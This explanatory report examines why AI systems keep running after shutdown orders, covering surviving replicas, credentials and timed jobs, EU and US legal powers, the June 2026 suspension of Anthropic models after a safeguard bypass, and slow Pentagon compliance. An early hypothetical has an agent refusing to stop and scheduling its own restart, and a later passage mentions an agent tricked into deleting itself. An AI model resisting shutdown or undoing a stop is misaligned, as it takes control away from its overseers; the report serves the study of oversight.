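# Why an AI system can keep running after it has been ordered shut down

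## What has to stop when an AI system is shut down

Shutting down an AI system means taking it out of operation, temporarily or permanently, along with everything that runs on its behalf. A shutdown order is a binding instruction to do this, and may come from a court, a regulator, a government or the governing body of the organisation that uses the system. Legislators tend to picture a shutdown as pressing a button. The European Union's AI Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Financial Express reported that in September 2026 the governor of California signed an executive order to advance an emergency "kill switch" for the most capable models.

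The button on an escalator stops the whole escalator. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, Perez (2026) argues that AI agents are different because the developer, the operator and the infrastructure company can each stop only part of the system. If one of them stops its part, the activity may continue in another.

### Model, program and system

A model is a trained network, stored as files of numbers called weights. It can only turn input into output. A program is the ordinary software that runs the model, holds its accounts and turns its output into actions. The system is the model, program, accounts, servers and connected services together. An agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks in several steps with little human involvement. The developer makes the model and the operator runs the system, and these are often different organisations.

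Suppose a public agency uses an agent to answer claims for housing benefit. A claimant fills in a form on the agency's website, and the program passes the text to the model. The model returns a request, in a fixed format, to look up the claimant's income. The program recognises the format, logs in to the income register with a credential (a password, key, token or certificate that lets a program use an account or service), and passes the answer back to the model. After a few rounds, the model returns the text of a decision letter and a request to pay. The program posts the letter and sends the payment instruction to the agency's bank, so the model never connects to the register or the bank itself.

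Suppose an official tells the agent that it will close at five o'clock, and the model returns the sentence "I decline to stop while claims are pending." The program finds no request in the sentence, so it writes it to a log or, at worst, mails it to a claimant. The refusal does not prevent an administrator from stopping the program at five. Perez gives the example of a model asked to send an email. The model only produces a request, and whether the email is sent depends on the program that holds the account. Since that program is conventional software, an administrator can stop it by conventional means, whatever the model produces, such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection.

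The argument has a limit. Suppose that instead of a protest, the model returns a well-formed request for a timed job that restarts the program at six. If the program's account has permission to create such jobs without approval, the program creates the job, as its builders designed it to do. Whether output that resists a shutdown has any effect therefore depends on what the program is permitted to do and who controls those permissions. Perez concludes that a stop has to rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent.

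### What can outlast the order

At five o'clock the administrator stops the program on the server she knows about. But a busy service seldom runs as one program on one server. The benefits agent may run as a dozen replicas, identical copies that share the load, managed by an orchestrator. This is software that keeps a set number of replicas running and replaces any that stop. If she stops one replica, the orchestrator starts another, because the signs of a deliberate stop are much like those of a crash.

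Other work starts on a timer. A scheduled job might have the agent reassess a thousand old claims at two each night, without going through the public website. Some work starts when another company's software calls in. For instance, the scanning service notifies the agent every time a paper letter arrives. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists things that can keep an agent's authority in effect after the process that launched it has ended, including queued messages, timers, delegated credentials, reservations and operations that an outside provider has already prepared. One example is a payment batch that the agent submitted on Monday for release on Thursday. The bank has already accepted it and may not check on Thursday whether the agent still exists.

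Credentials remain valid after the program stops because they exist separately from it. The income register accepts requests from any software that presents the right key, and that key may remain in a configuration file, in a backup or on a contractor's laptop long after the last replica has been shut down.

The benefits agent may also hand parts of its work to sub-agents, one that translates letters and another that checks bank details. *Law at the Speed of AI*, a 2026 legal paper, repeats an observation cited by the legal scholar Noam Kolt that stopping an agent may require intervening on each of its sub-agents.

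The helpers can also be shared. Zhu and Wang construct a case in which a remote worker acts under two separate authorities, only one of which has ended. Deleting the worker would halt work that the second authority still permits, but leaving it alone could let unfinished work under the first authority go ahead. If the translation helper also serves the tax office, the agency cannot switch it off without stopping the tax office's work too.

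Suppliers hold copies too. The contractor that built the program may keep a test installation for tracing faults, and the cloud company may hold automatic backups. Perez observes of digital orders in general that requiring one party to delete a file may leave other parties' copies intact. A stored file of the model's weights does nothing by itself, but anyone who has it, a suitable server and a program to run it can run the model again.

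### Kinds of stop

People treat half a dozen words for stopping an AI system as interchangeable, but an order that uses the wrong one can allow the system to keep running legally.

A suspension is a stop intended to be temporary. In June 2026 Anthropic took two of its models offline for all users after a United States export-control directive, and by 1 July it had restored access. Perez writes that the company "withdrew" the models, using the word in its ordinary sense, but European product law uses it more narrowly. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the AI Act's list of definitions, defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Withdrawing a system does not by itself stop the benefits agency from using the copy it received last year.

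Recall is broader. The same list defines it as returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service, or disabling its use, when the provider has already made it available to deployers (the Act's word for operators). Perez cites this wording as the reason the market authorities' powers extend to a system in operation. The *Article 3* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which marks the Act's recent amendments, repeats both definitions word for word.

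Decommissioning is the planned and permanent retirement of a system with its accounts, servers and data. The Australian Government's *Decommission*, part of a technical standard for public bodies, uses the term for retiring an entire production system, as distinct from a model, a data set or a piece of infrastructure. Under the government's *Statement 40*, agencies tell staff, partners and users the schedule, the reasons and the expected effects. Its *Statement 41* then requires them to disable the dedicated computing resources, wipe servers and storage, and end the cloud services. For agents, the addendum in *Decommission* extends decommissioning to each agent's processes, memory, tools and logs.

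Statement 41 also requires agencies to keep the system's compliance records, including those from the retirement itself, for later audits. An operator who deletes data before separating out these records may destroy the only evidence that the system stopped.

In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete models it had developed with users' biometric data, because deleting only the photographs would have left the company with the face-recognition model it had trained on them. Deleting a model's files does not necessarily stop a program that has already loaded the weights into memory, and it does not remove copies stored elsewhere.

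Termination is a state, whereas suspension and decommissioning are actions. A system is terminated when no copy of it is running and none of its credentials work. A suspension or a botched decommissioning can leave copies running or credentials working. Somebody can rebuild a terminated system if its weights remain in storage, so an authority that wants the capability gone also has to order the weights deleted.

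Shutting down an agent also does not correct its past mistakes. A claimant whom it wrongly refused still does not have the money, and other databases may still record the refusal. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed systems leave behind, argues that retired systems can go on influencing behaviour and decisions. That is a reason to review the agent's past decisions, but the shutdown can be complete before the review is finished.

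### Four moments

Accounts of a shutdown often give one date, but at least four could qualify: the day someone issues the order, the day the public service goes offline, the day the operator revokes the system's access, and the day someone confirms that the system has stopped running.

At the benefits agency, the director signs the order on Monday morning, but nothing technical changes until that evening, when the web team replaces the claims page with a notice. This only stops the public from reaching the agent, though to claimants and journalists the system appears to be off. At two the next morning, the scheduled job starts as usual, logs in to the income register and reassesses its thousand claims.

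This gap can last a long time. *Credentials Residue* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, describes a hypothetical company that has retired a meeting-summary tool. Six months later, a security auditor asks why an application that nobody recognises can still read the company's Google Workspace. The team had deleted the user interface but left the access grant, a database account and a data set of customer transcripts in place. The example doesn't show how often this happens, but it is plausible because removing a web page and a database account are separate tasks that often fall to separate teams.

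On Wednesday the agency's identity team revokes the agent's credentials, making them invalid before they would have expired. This is the first of the four moments to affect the nightly job. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's active session, from deprovisioning, which permanently removes its identity and all its permissions. An agency that only revokes credentials may leave behind what the paper calls a "persistent backdoor". Zhu and Wang add that revoking one token leaves open what happens to credentials derived from it and to work that another service has already accepted. The question about accepted work applies to Thursday's payment batch.

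They tested this on a small scale, with scripted runs and no outside provider. In two runs the controller only cancelled the task, and an action that was already scheduled went through. In a third, the controller also barred new grants of authority, and the scheduled action still went through. The action was blocked only when the receiving service had its own barrier, which rejected anything that relied on the old authority. They ran these tests themselves, on their own design. The results show that a late action can get past a cancellation, but not how often this happens in practice. They also show that the missing control has to be at the bank as well as at the agency.

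The fourth moment comes when someone can show that nothing is left. Zhu and Wang allow three findings: stopped, not stopped, and indeterminate. "Indeterminate" applies when evidence is missing or contradictory, and under their rules it never becomes "stopped" just because time has passed. If the contractor does not reply to the agency's letter about its test installation, the correct entry in the file is still "indeterminate", however many weeks go by. A finding of "stopped" covers only the services the operator listed, so it does not cover an unlisted copy.

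The moments need not come in this order. In an emergency, the identity team may revoke every credential within minutes while the public page stays up, collecting claims that no one will process. The more common confusion arises when an earlier moment has passed but a later one has not. On Monday night the benefits agent was past the second moment but nowhere near the fourth, because it still had a dozen replicas, a live register account, two helpers and an outstanding payment batch.

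### Why operation continues

Perez had two language models classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found no stop of any kind in about 80 percent of them. Some of the reasons a system keeps running after a shutdown order are technical, but many are not. The order may be badly written, the organisation may not want to comply or may be unable to work without the system, and the authority may have no power over the company that owns the servers. The agent's own behaviour may also keep it running. Researchers do not yet know whether designers can build an agent that accepts correction and shutdown, a disposition called corrigibility.

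When no one checks that a system has been shut down, each of the other causes is harder to see. *AI Debris* calls governance that looks strong in documents but fails in practice "paper compliance." Everalbum had to confirm its deletions in a sworn statement, and Perez notes that an outsider cannot easily confirm that a model is gone. According to Financial Express, the California order calls for independent and continuing verification that shutdown mechanisms work.

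| Cause | What keeps the system running | How it could show at the benefits agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defective order | The order names the wrong party or only part of the system | The order covers "the claims website"; the nightly job continues |
| Unwilling or dependent organisation | Managers want the system, or staff cannot do the work without it | Caseworkers still open the agent through an internal screen |
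| Surviving credentials | Keys and accounts still work | The income register records new lookups from the agent's account |
| Surviving copies | A replica, backup or supplier's installation runs or restarts | The contractor's test installation still answers claims |
| No power to compel | The authority cannot bind whoever controls the servers | A foreign hosting company leaves the order unanswered |
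| The agent's own conduct | The agent uses its permissions to avoid or undo the stop | A new timed job appears under the agent's own account |
| No check | Nobody tests the operator's statement that the system is off | The file holds a signed closure form and no server records |

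## Who can order an AI system stopped, and what the order must say

The director of the housing-benefit agency can switch off her own agent without a special law because the agency runs it, but an outside authority needs a law that gives it the power. As of December 2026, the European Union has several such powers, though some of the duties behind them have not yet taken effect. South Korea has a narrow one. The United States has none written for AI, but in June its government had two of the world's most capable models taken offline at ninety minutes' notice.

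### Europe and South Korea

Five articles of the EU's AI Act contain the relevant rules. In the Act, a "provider" is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. A market surveillance authority is the national body that checks whether products on sale are safe and lawful.

| Article | Who acts | On what finding | What follows | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14(4)(e) | Provider of a high-risk system | None; this is a design duty | The person overseeing the system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state | Before sale |
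| 20 | Provider | It has reason to consider that the system breaches the Act | It must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system | Immediately |
| 26(5) | Deployer (the operator) | It has reason to consider that normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | It must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority | Must inform them without undue delay |
| 79 | Market surveillance authority | It has evaluated a system that may be dangerous and found a breach | It must order correction, withdrawal or recall | Set by the authority, at most 15 working days |
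| 93 | European Commission | It considers the measure necessary and appropriate | It may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | None fixed |

The benefits agent would count as high-risk because it decides who receives public assistance. Suppose caseworkers notice that it keeps refusing tenants with hyphenated surnames. Under Article 26(5), the agency must suspend the agent and tell the supplier and the authority, without waiting for an order. But this duty applies only if the agency itself judges that there is a risk, and it loses its claims service if it does.

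If the agency does nothing, the authority can use Article 79, which requires it to evaluate the system first. It can then demand action within a day or two, or allow up to 15 working days, or less where other product law sets a shorter limit. In 15 working days, which is three weeks, the nightly job could reassess about 21,000 claims. If the deadline passes without adequate action, the authority must take provisional measures, such as prohibiting the system on its national market.

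Article 93 applies to the model underlying an AI system. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with a request made under this article. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Amendments have postponed Articles 14, 20 and 26 until December 2027 for systems like the benefits agent. Articles 79 and 93 have applied since August 2026, but an authority that relies on Article 79 must identify a breach, and there are fewer rules to breach until the high-risk duties begin.

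Perez objects that the Act requires a means of stopping an AI system but does not specify who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or when operation may resume. This criticism fits Articles 14 and 26 better than Article 79, which names an authority and the finding it must make. He is right about resumption, since none of the three articles sets out how a stopped system returns to service, beyond the general duty to comply with the Act.

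South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. According to Perez, a shutdown can happen only when an agency requests it.

### The United States

Perez finds that no American law written for AI gives an official the power to halt a running system. Executive Order 14,409, signed a week before the June directive, identifies risks from agents but does not establish who may order one stopped. State AI laws mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose.

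Officials therefore use powers that legislators created for other purposes. California's motor-vehicle department suspended the permits of Cruise, a driverless-taxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Trade regulators have ordered companies to delete models. A court can issue an injunction, but the applicant has to show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. Each of these powers depends on a permit to suspend, a rule the company has broken or a victim who comes forward. Perez argues that courts and agencies deal badly with small harms spread over many people, and worst with a catastrophe that unfolds before anyone can build a case. The wrongly refused tenants are an example of the first kind of harm.

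The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would create a dedicated federal power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January.

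Lieu's published draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover an AI system only if the computing power used to develop it cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and the company offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test would exclude a new model in its first year on sale. Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that the government stopped in June, had earned nothing in 2025. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write the detailed rules and could close this gap, because the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards.

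Companies within the bill's scope would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The term includes sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring mechanism, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. It excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that this exclusion makes it unclear whether the bill would apply to the July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, which began inside a test.

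A company that breaks the rules would face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, rising to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, $20 million is about fifteen times what it earns from the system in a day. But a company earning $25 billion a year from a system takes in about $68 million a day, so the penalty would cost it less than losing that revenue. Such a company has more to fear from another clause, which lets the Secretary refer a violation to the Attorney General for a civil action.

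California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. The order gave a state agency until 16 November to submit recommendations, including on whether the law should require a kill switch for the most capable models, but did not create one itself. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that contained such a requirement, according to CalMatters in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The law he signed in 2025 instead requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

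The recommendations go much further than the order. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the Governor of California, lists a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a UA.News article citing the Anadolu news agency, gives the proposed conditions. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The shutdown order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order when the danger has passed.

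California's proposed power could therefore apply before anyone is hurt, whereas the federal bill requires an incident to have occurred. It is also meant as a last resort, which Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* describes as being for cases where the developer "cannot or will not" contain the danger. The state will not have this power unless legislators pass a bill. Late in November Newsom said that his administration had drafted one and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

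### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Claude Fable 5, which the public could use from 9 June, had filters called classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

Anthropic later told the press that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, so that the public version would identify software vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit them. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) repeats Anthropic's account that the government acted after learning of the researchers' report.

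On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive suspending access to both models by any foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. The government cited national-security authorities in general terms, but it has not published the directive or stated its precise legal basis, and it disclosed no specific national-security finding.

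The directive did not bar Americans, but an email address and a payment card do not show a customer's citizenship. Anthropic said that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it had to cut off everyone to be sure of cutting off every foreign national.

Anthropic complied but contested the decision. It argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable capabilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

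By 26 June the government had loosened the restrictions on Mythos. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the demonstrated bypass. Access resumed on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, after a 19-day shutdown.

The order took effect quickly mainly because it went to one company that could cut off every user itself. Customers' programs send text to Fable 5 over a connection that Anthropic can close, so nobody had to search customers' servers or wait for customers to act. The government also did not need a judge's approval first. The model was only three days old, so its users could go back to what they had used the week before.

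An order to stop the benefits agent would not have these advantages. Suppose the contractor had built the agent on Fable 5. The directive would have cut off its model on 12 June, but left its program, its register account and its timed jobs in place. Each night the job would have started, failed to reach the model and ended. On 1 July, or on the first night after access returned, the agent would have resumed reassessing claims without anyone at the agency deciding that it should. If the contractor had set up the program to switch to another company's model when Fable 5 was unavailable, the reassessments might have continued every night.

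### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez thinks that any law on stopping a dangerous system has to answer four questions. What is it technically possible to stop, and at what risk? Who may stop it? What evidence is enough? Whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence? The answers are easy for an escalator, because anyone may press the red button, the danger is in plain view, and no expertise is needed. In June, Anthropic clearly could cut access, but it and the government disagreed about the evidence, and there was no agreement on who should have the last word.

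A machine may keep running even when it is clear who can stop it and how. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him and the marked stop button without pressing it, and he died ten days later.

Perez reports that roughly 80 percent of AI incidents involved no stop. He drew some 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and had two language models from different laboratories code each case independently under a protocol he had fixed in advance. He retained 1,213 cases, of which only about 240 involved a stop of any kind.

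He also examined what was missing in cases where a stop had been possible but did not happen. The main gap was legal authority in cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, where somebody had a practical way to intervene but nobody had a clear right to use it. In cases involving vehicles, robots and agents, the main gap was the technical means. A new statute could help with missing authority almost at once, but it would have to make companies build the missing technical means first. The benefits agent could have both problems, because it does economic harm and acts through several connected services.

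Stops were more common where systems had more autonomy, but this does not show that autonomous systems are easier to stop. Police and regulators respond quickly when a driverless car hits someone, whereas a biased score may cause harm for years before anyone investigates.

The 80 percent figure also needs care because it covers only reported incidents, and the true rate across all failing systems could be higher or lower. The database will miss many systems that an operator quietly switched off before they did much harm, as well as harms that nobody noticed. Whether a stop "was possible" is a judgement about something that did not happen, often based on a short news report. Agreement between two language models gives some protection against one model's errors, but models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

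Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. He found no provision for halting a running model in any leading developer's own safety framework. The survey shows how little lawmakers have settled in advance. Officials may still have general powers to act, like the one the Commerce Department used in June, which the survey leaves out because it covers only rules about AI.

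### The case against broad powers

If Anthropic's account of the bypass is right, the June directive cut users off for 19 days and improved safety very little. The cyber-defenders for whom the company had made Mythos 5 were among those who lost access. Outsiders cannot check whether the government had better evidence, because it published none.

A stop can also do damage that continues after it ends. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked the measure as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that failed. Rigs still left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A blanket order against AI agents in public services would raise the same objection and would also stop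 payments to people whose claims the agents had handled correctly.

The power to order a shutdown can also be misused politically. An official who can take a company's main product offline in 90 minutes has leverage over that company in every other dispute between them. Nothing Perez cites shows that the June directive was retaliation, but secrecy makes the suspicion hard to rebut. Political pressure can also discourage a shutdown, since a governor may hesitate to act against a large employer in his own state.

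A stop mechanism is also a target for people with no authority to use it. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that attackers had built to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. If a law requires every large system to have a kill switch, every company will also have to secure its switch against attackers.

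These are better reasons to limit a power to stop AI systems than to have no such power, because governments without one have found other ways to intervene. In the same month as the directive, OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. OpenAI complied under protest, but the request rested on voluntary agreements, so there was no order to challenge in court.

A statute can at least require a stated finding and set a time limit. Under the US Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own emergency order when a lawsuit is impracticable, but the order lasts no more than 60 days. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such limit. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. The order would stay in force while the Secretary considered the request, and no answer within five days would count as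 a refusal. California's proposal is better on duration because it would require officials to lift the order once the danger has passed.

### What an executable order names

An authority that has the power can still waste it on an order that nobody can carry out. For the benefits agent, a workable order might read like this:

> This order is addressed to the Housing Benefit Agency, which runs the claims agent, and to its contractor, which holds a test installation. By 17:00 on Monday, stop every running copy of the agent, under whatever name or version, and cancel its nightly job. Revoke its access to the income register and recall any payment instruction that the bank has not yet carried out. The translation helper may keep working for the tax office but must accept nothing from the agency. Keep the model's files and all logs. By 17:00 on Wednesday, send the authority a signed list of every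 copy and its status, along with the register's own access records since Monday. Do not restart the agent until the authority has confirmed in writing that the agent has passed the authority's test on claims from tenants with hyphenated surnames. This order expires after sixty days unless the authority renews it.

The order must be addressed to both the agency and the contractor because the agency cannot switch off an installation on the contractor's machines. Both need a way to check that the order is genuine, such as calling a telephone number they already have for the authority. Otherwise, someone could shut down the claims service with a forged order.

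The object is the activity that has to end, described in words that leave little room for interpretation. "Recall" would be a poor choice, because when the US road-safety regulator recalled two million Teslas in 2023 over their Autosteer feature, the company sent out a software update and every car stayed on the road. The phrase "under whatever name or version" guards against the use of a near-identical replacement. After the court blocked the drilling moratorium, the Department of the Interior withdrew it and issued a second one to the same effect. An appeals court held that the department was not in contempt, because the injunction covered only the measure it named. An agency ordered to stop "Claims Agent 3.1" could make the same argument if it had just installed 3.2.

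The order must also match what the recipient can do. The Commerce Department's order named foreign nationals, whom Anthropic could not identify, so it affected far more people than its text described. That is why the order to the agency mentions the translation helper, which the tax office also uses.

The list of copies includes stored ones, which the agency must keep because investigators may need them to find out what went wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act would likewise require a company to preserve the model's weights and operating records. Any order to delete the files should come after the investigation.

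A deadline has to allow for work already under way. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, the order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air continue to their soonest planned landing. For the benefits agent, someone has to decide what happens to a payment that is halfway to a tenant's account. The order must also cover anything that could set the system going again. In 2013 a parked oil train at Nantes in Quebec caught fire, and firefighters shut down its locomotive, as railway instructions directed. With no engine running to supply the air brakes and too few hand brakes set, the train rolled downhill into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where 47 people died. To keep the benefits agent from starting again, the order must require that its nightly job be cancelled and its register account revoked.

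Part of the proof comes from outside the agency, in the register's access records, which show whether the agent's account is still in use. A signed list shows only what the agency believes. Similarly, under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company confirms that it has carried out the order, and the government then checks by audit, inspection or other forensic review.

Current AI rules omit restart conditions more often than any other part of a stop order. The order grounding the 737 MAX set no date for the aircraft's return. The regulator lifted it twenty months later, in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again. Anthropic's new classifier served a similar purpose in June, but the public had no stated condition to judge it against. The restart test for the benefits agent has to check the fault that led to the order. Otherwise the agency could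 improve something else, call the agent upgraded and switch it back on while it still refuses tenants with hyphenated surnames.

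## Why organisations keep using a system they were told to stop

Even a well-written order has to be carried out by people who may have reasons to delay. Four documented cases illustrate those reasons: the US military's use of Anthropic's language model Claude, an algorithm that set home-care hours in Arkansas, ShotSpotter's gunshot sensors and Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras. Only the first involves a large language model, but most of the obstacles were contracts, habits and missing alternatives, which could also keep the housing-benefit agent running. In the ShotSpotter and Flock cases, a city cancelled its contract or let it lapse, and assumed that the equipment would stop operating. No court or regulator gave an order in those two cases.

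### No replacement ready

In a post on 27 February 2026, President Trump directed every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, and Anthropic had refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared the company a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its products in their work for the Pentagon.

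The Departments of State, the Treasury, and Health and Human Services said they had stopped using Anthropic's tools by the following Monday, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* (2026). The Pentagon took about eight months to stop. Within hours of Trump's post, American forces attacked Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Engadget's *The US reportedly used Anthropic's AI for its attack on Iran*.

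The Pentagon had nothing to switch to because Anthropic was still the only AI company with models on its classified systems in early March, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Claude was also used in Maven, a platform from the software company Palantir that analyses intelligence and helps to pick targets. Maven contained prompts and workflows (chains of automated tasks) that developers had built with Anthropic's programming tool, according to Reuters reporting in Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). To replace Claude, Palantir would have to install another model and rebuild parts of its software.

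Estimates of how long this would take differed widely. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start moving off the products in use against Iran. Newsmax's *US Used Anthropic's Claude AI in Iran Attacks* (2026) reported that sources had told Defense One that replacing Claude could take three months or longer. Joe Saunders, the head of a government contractor, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The six-month deadline was therefore tight but not unreasonable.

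The delay caused problems, but so did the rush to stop using Claude. One official said that staff were now using Microsoft Excel to do by hand the searches Claude had done for them. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University analyst and former defence official, told Scientific American that she worried people would check the new model for Claude's mistakes while it made different ones. At the benefits agency, caseworkers who have learned to double-check the agent's arithmetic might not notice when its replacement misreads names.

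Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, conceded to reporters in September that relying on one model had been a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). An organisation with one supplier and no fallback will be slow to obey an order to stop, because it has nothing to switch to.

### What a phase-out permits

A phase-out lets an organisation lawfully keep using a system for a while. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days, until early September, to remove Anthropic's products. Only she could grant an exemption, and only for critical national-security work with no viable alternative. Units that wanted one had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. She told commanders to start with the most critical systems, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence, according to Reuters'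 *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026). Contractors had to certify compliance by the same deadline.

These terms were sensible, but the published accounts of the memo mention nothing that stopped staff from building new things on Claude in the meantime. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. Each new workflow added to the work of removing Claude. Maven was still using Claude in late March, when the Pentagon reportedly made Maven a "program of record". That status makes it easier for the rest of the military to adopt Maven, as Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) noted.

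Some people also expected the order to be lifted. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to phase Claude out slowly, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Contractors wondered whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly.

The bet had some basis. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that by June a court had curbed the wider ban, agencies wanted Anthropic's newer Mythos model, and the White House had given them no guidance. *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (FedScoop, 2026) reported that in early September the commerce secretary suggested that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", while Michael insisted that the company was still a supply-chain risk. Staff who hear their leaders disagree about an order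 will tend to do the easy parts and leave the hard parts until somebody settles the matter.

It is still unclear exactly when the Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's AI. On 10 September, after the deadline, Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved "months ago". He expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 13 October that Palantir's technology chief considered the replacement complete, with no effect on operations. The department eventually announced that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* put this at eight months after the designation.

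People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department had used Claude for research, analysis and intelligence until the week before that announcement. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish account of the BBC's report, adds that nobody has explained why the Pentagon missed its deadline. An exemption from Davies could have made the extra weeks lawful. The BBC's sources were anonymous, but Michael and Palantir had an interest in making the move look easy. Michael's 90 percent figure also gives little information about the remaining tenth, which was probably the hardest to replace.

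### A new rule for the old algorithm

Arkansas's Department of Human Services runs ARChoices, a programme that pays for home care for disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Nurses used to judge how many hours of help each person needed. Then the department brought in an algorithm called RUGs, some people's hours fell, and seven of them sued.

On 7 February 2017 a court barred the Arkansas Department of Human Services from reassessing the plaintiffs and cutting their hours under the RUGs algorithm, according to the department's website. The department could still use the algorithm for everyone else in a programme that served about 8,800 people (Associated Press, 2018). Fifteen months later, Judge Wendell Griffen extended the ban to the whole state.

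Griffen found that the department had adopted the algorithm without properly telling the public what was changing. His order of 14 May 2018 therefore barred its use "unless or until" the department had "properly promulgated" the rule, meaning issued it by the correct legal procedure. The order was not based on a finding that the algorithm was wrong or unsafe.

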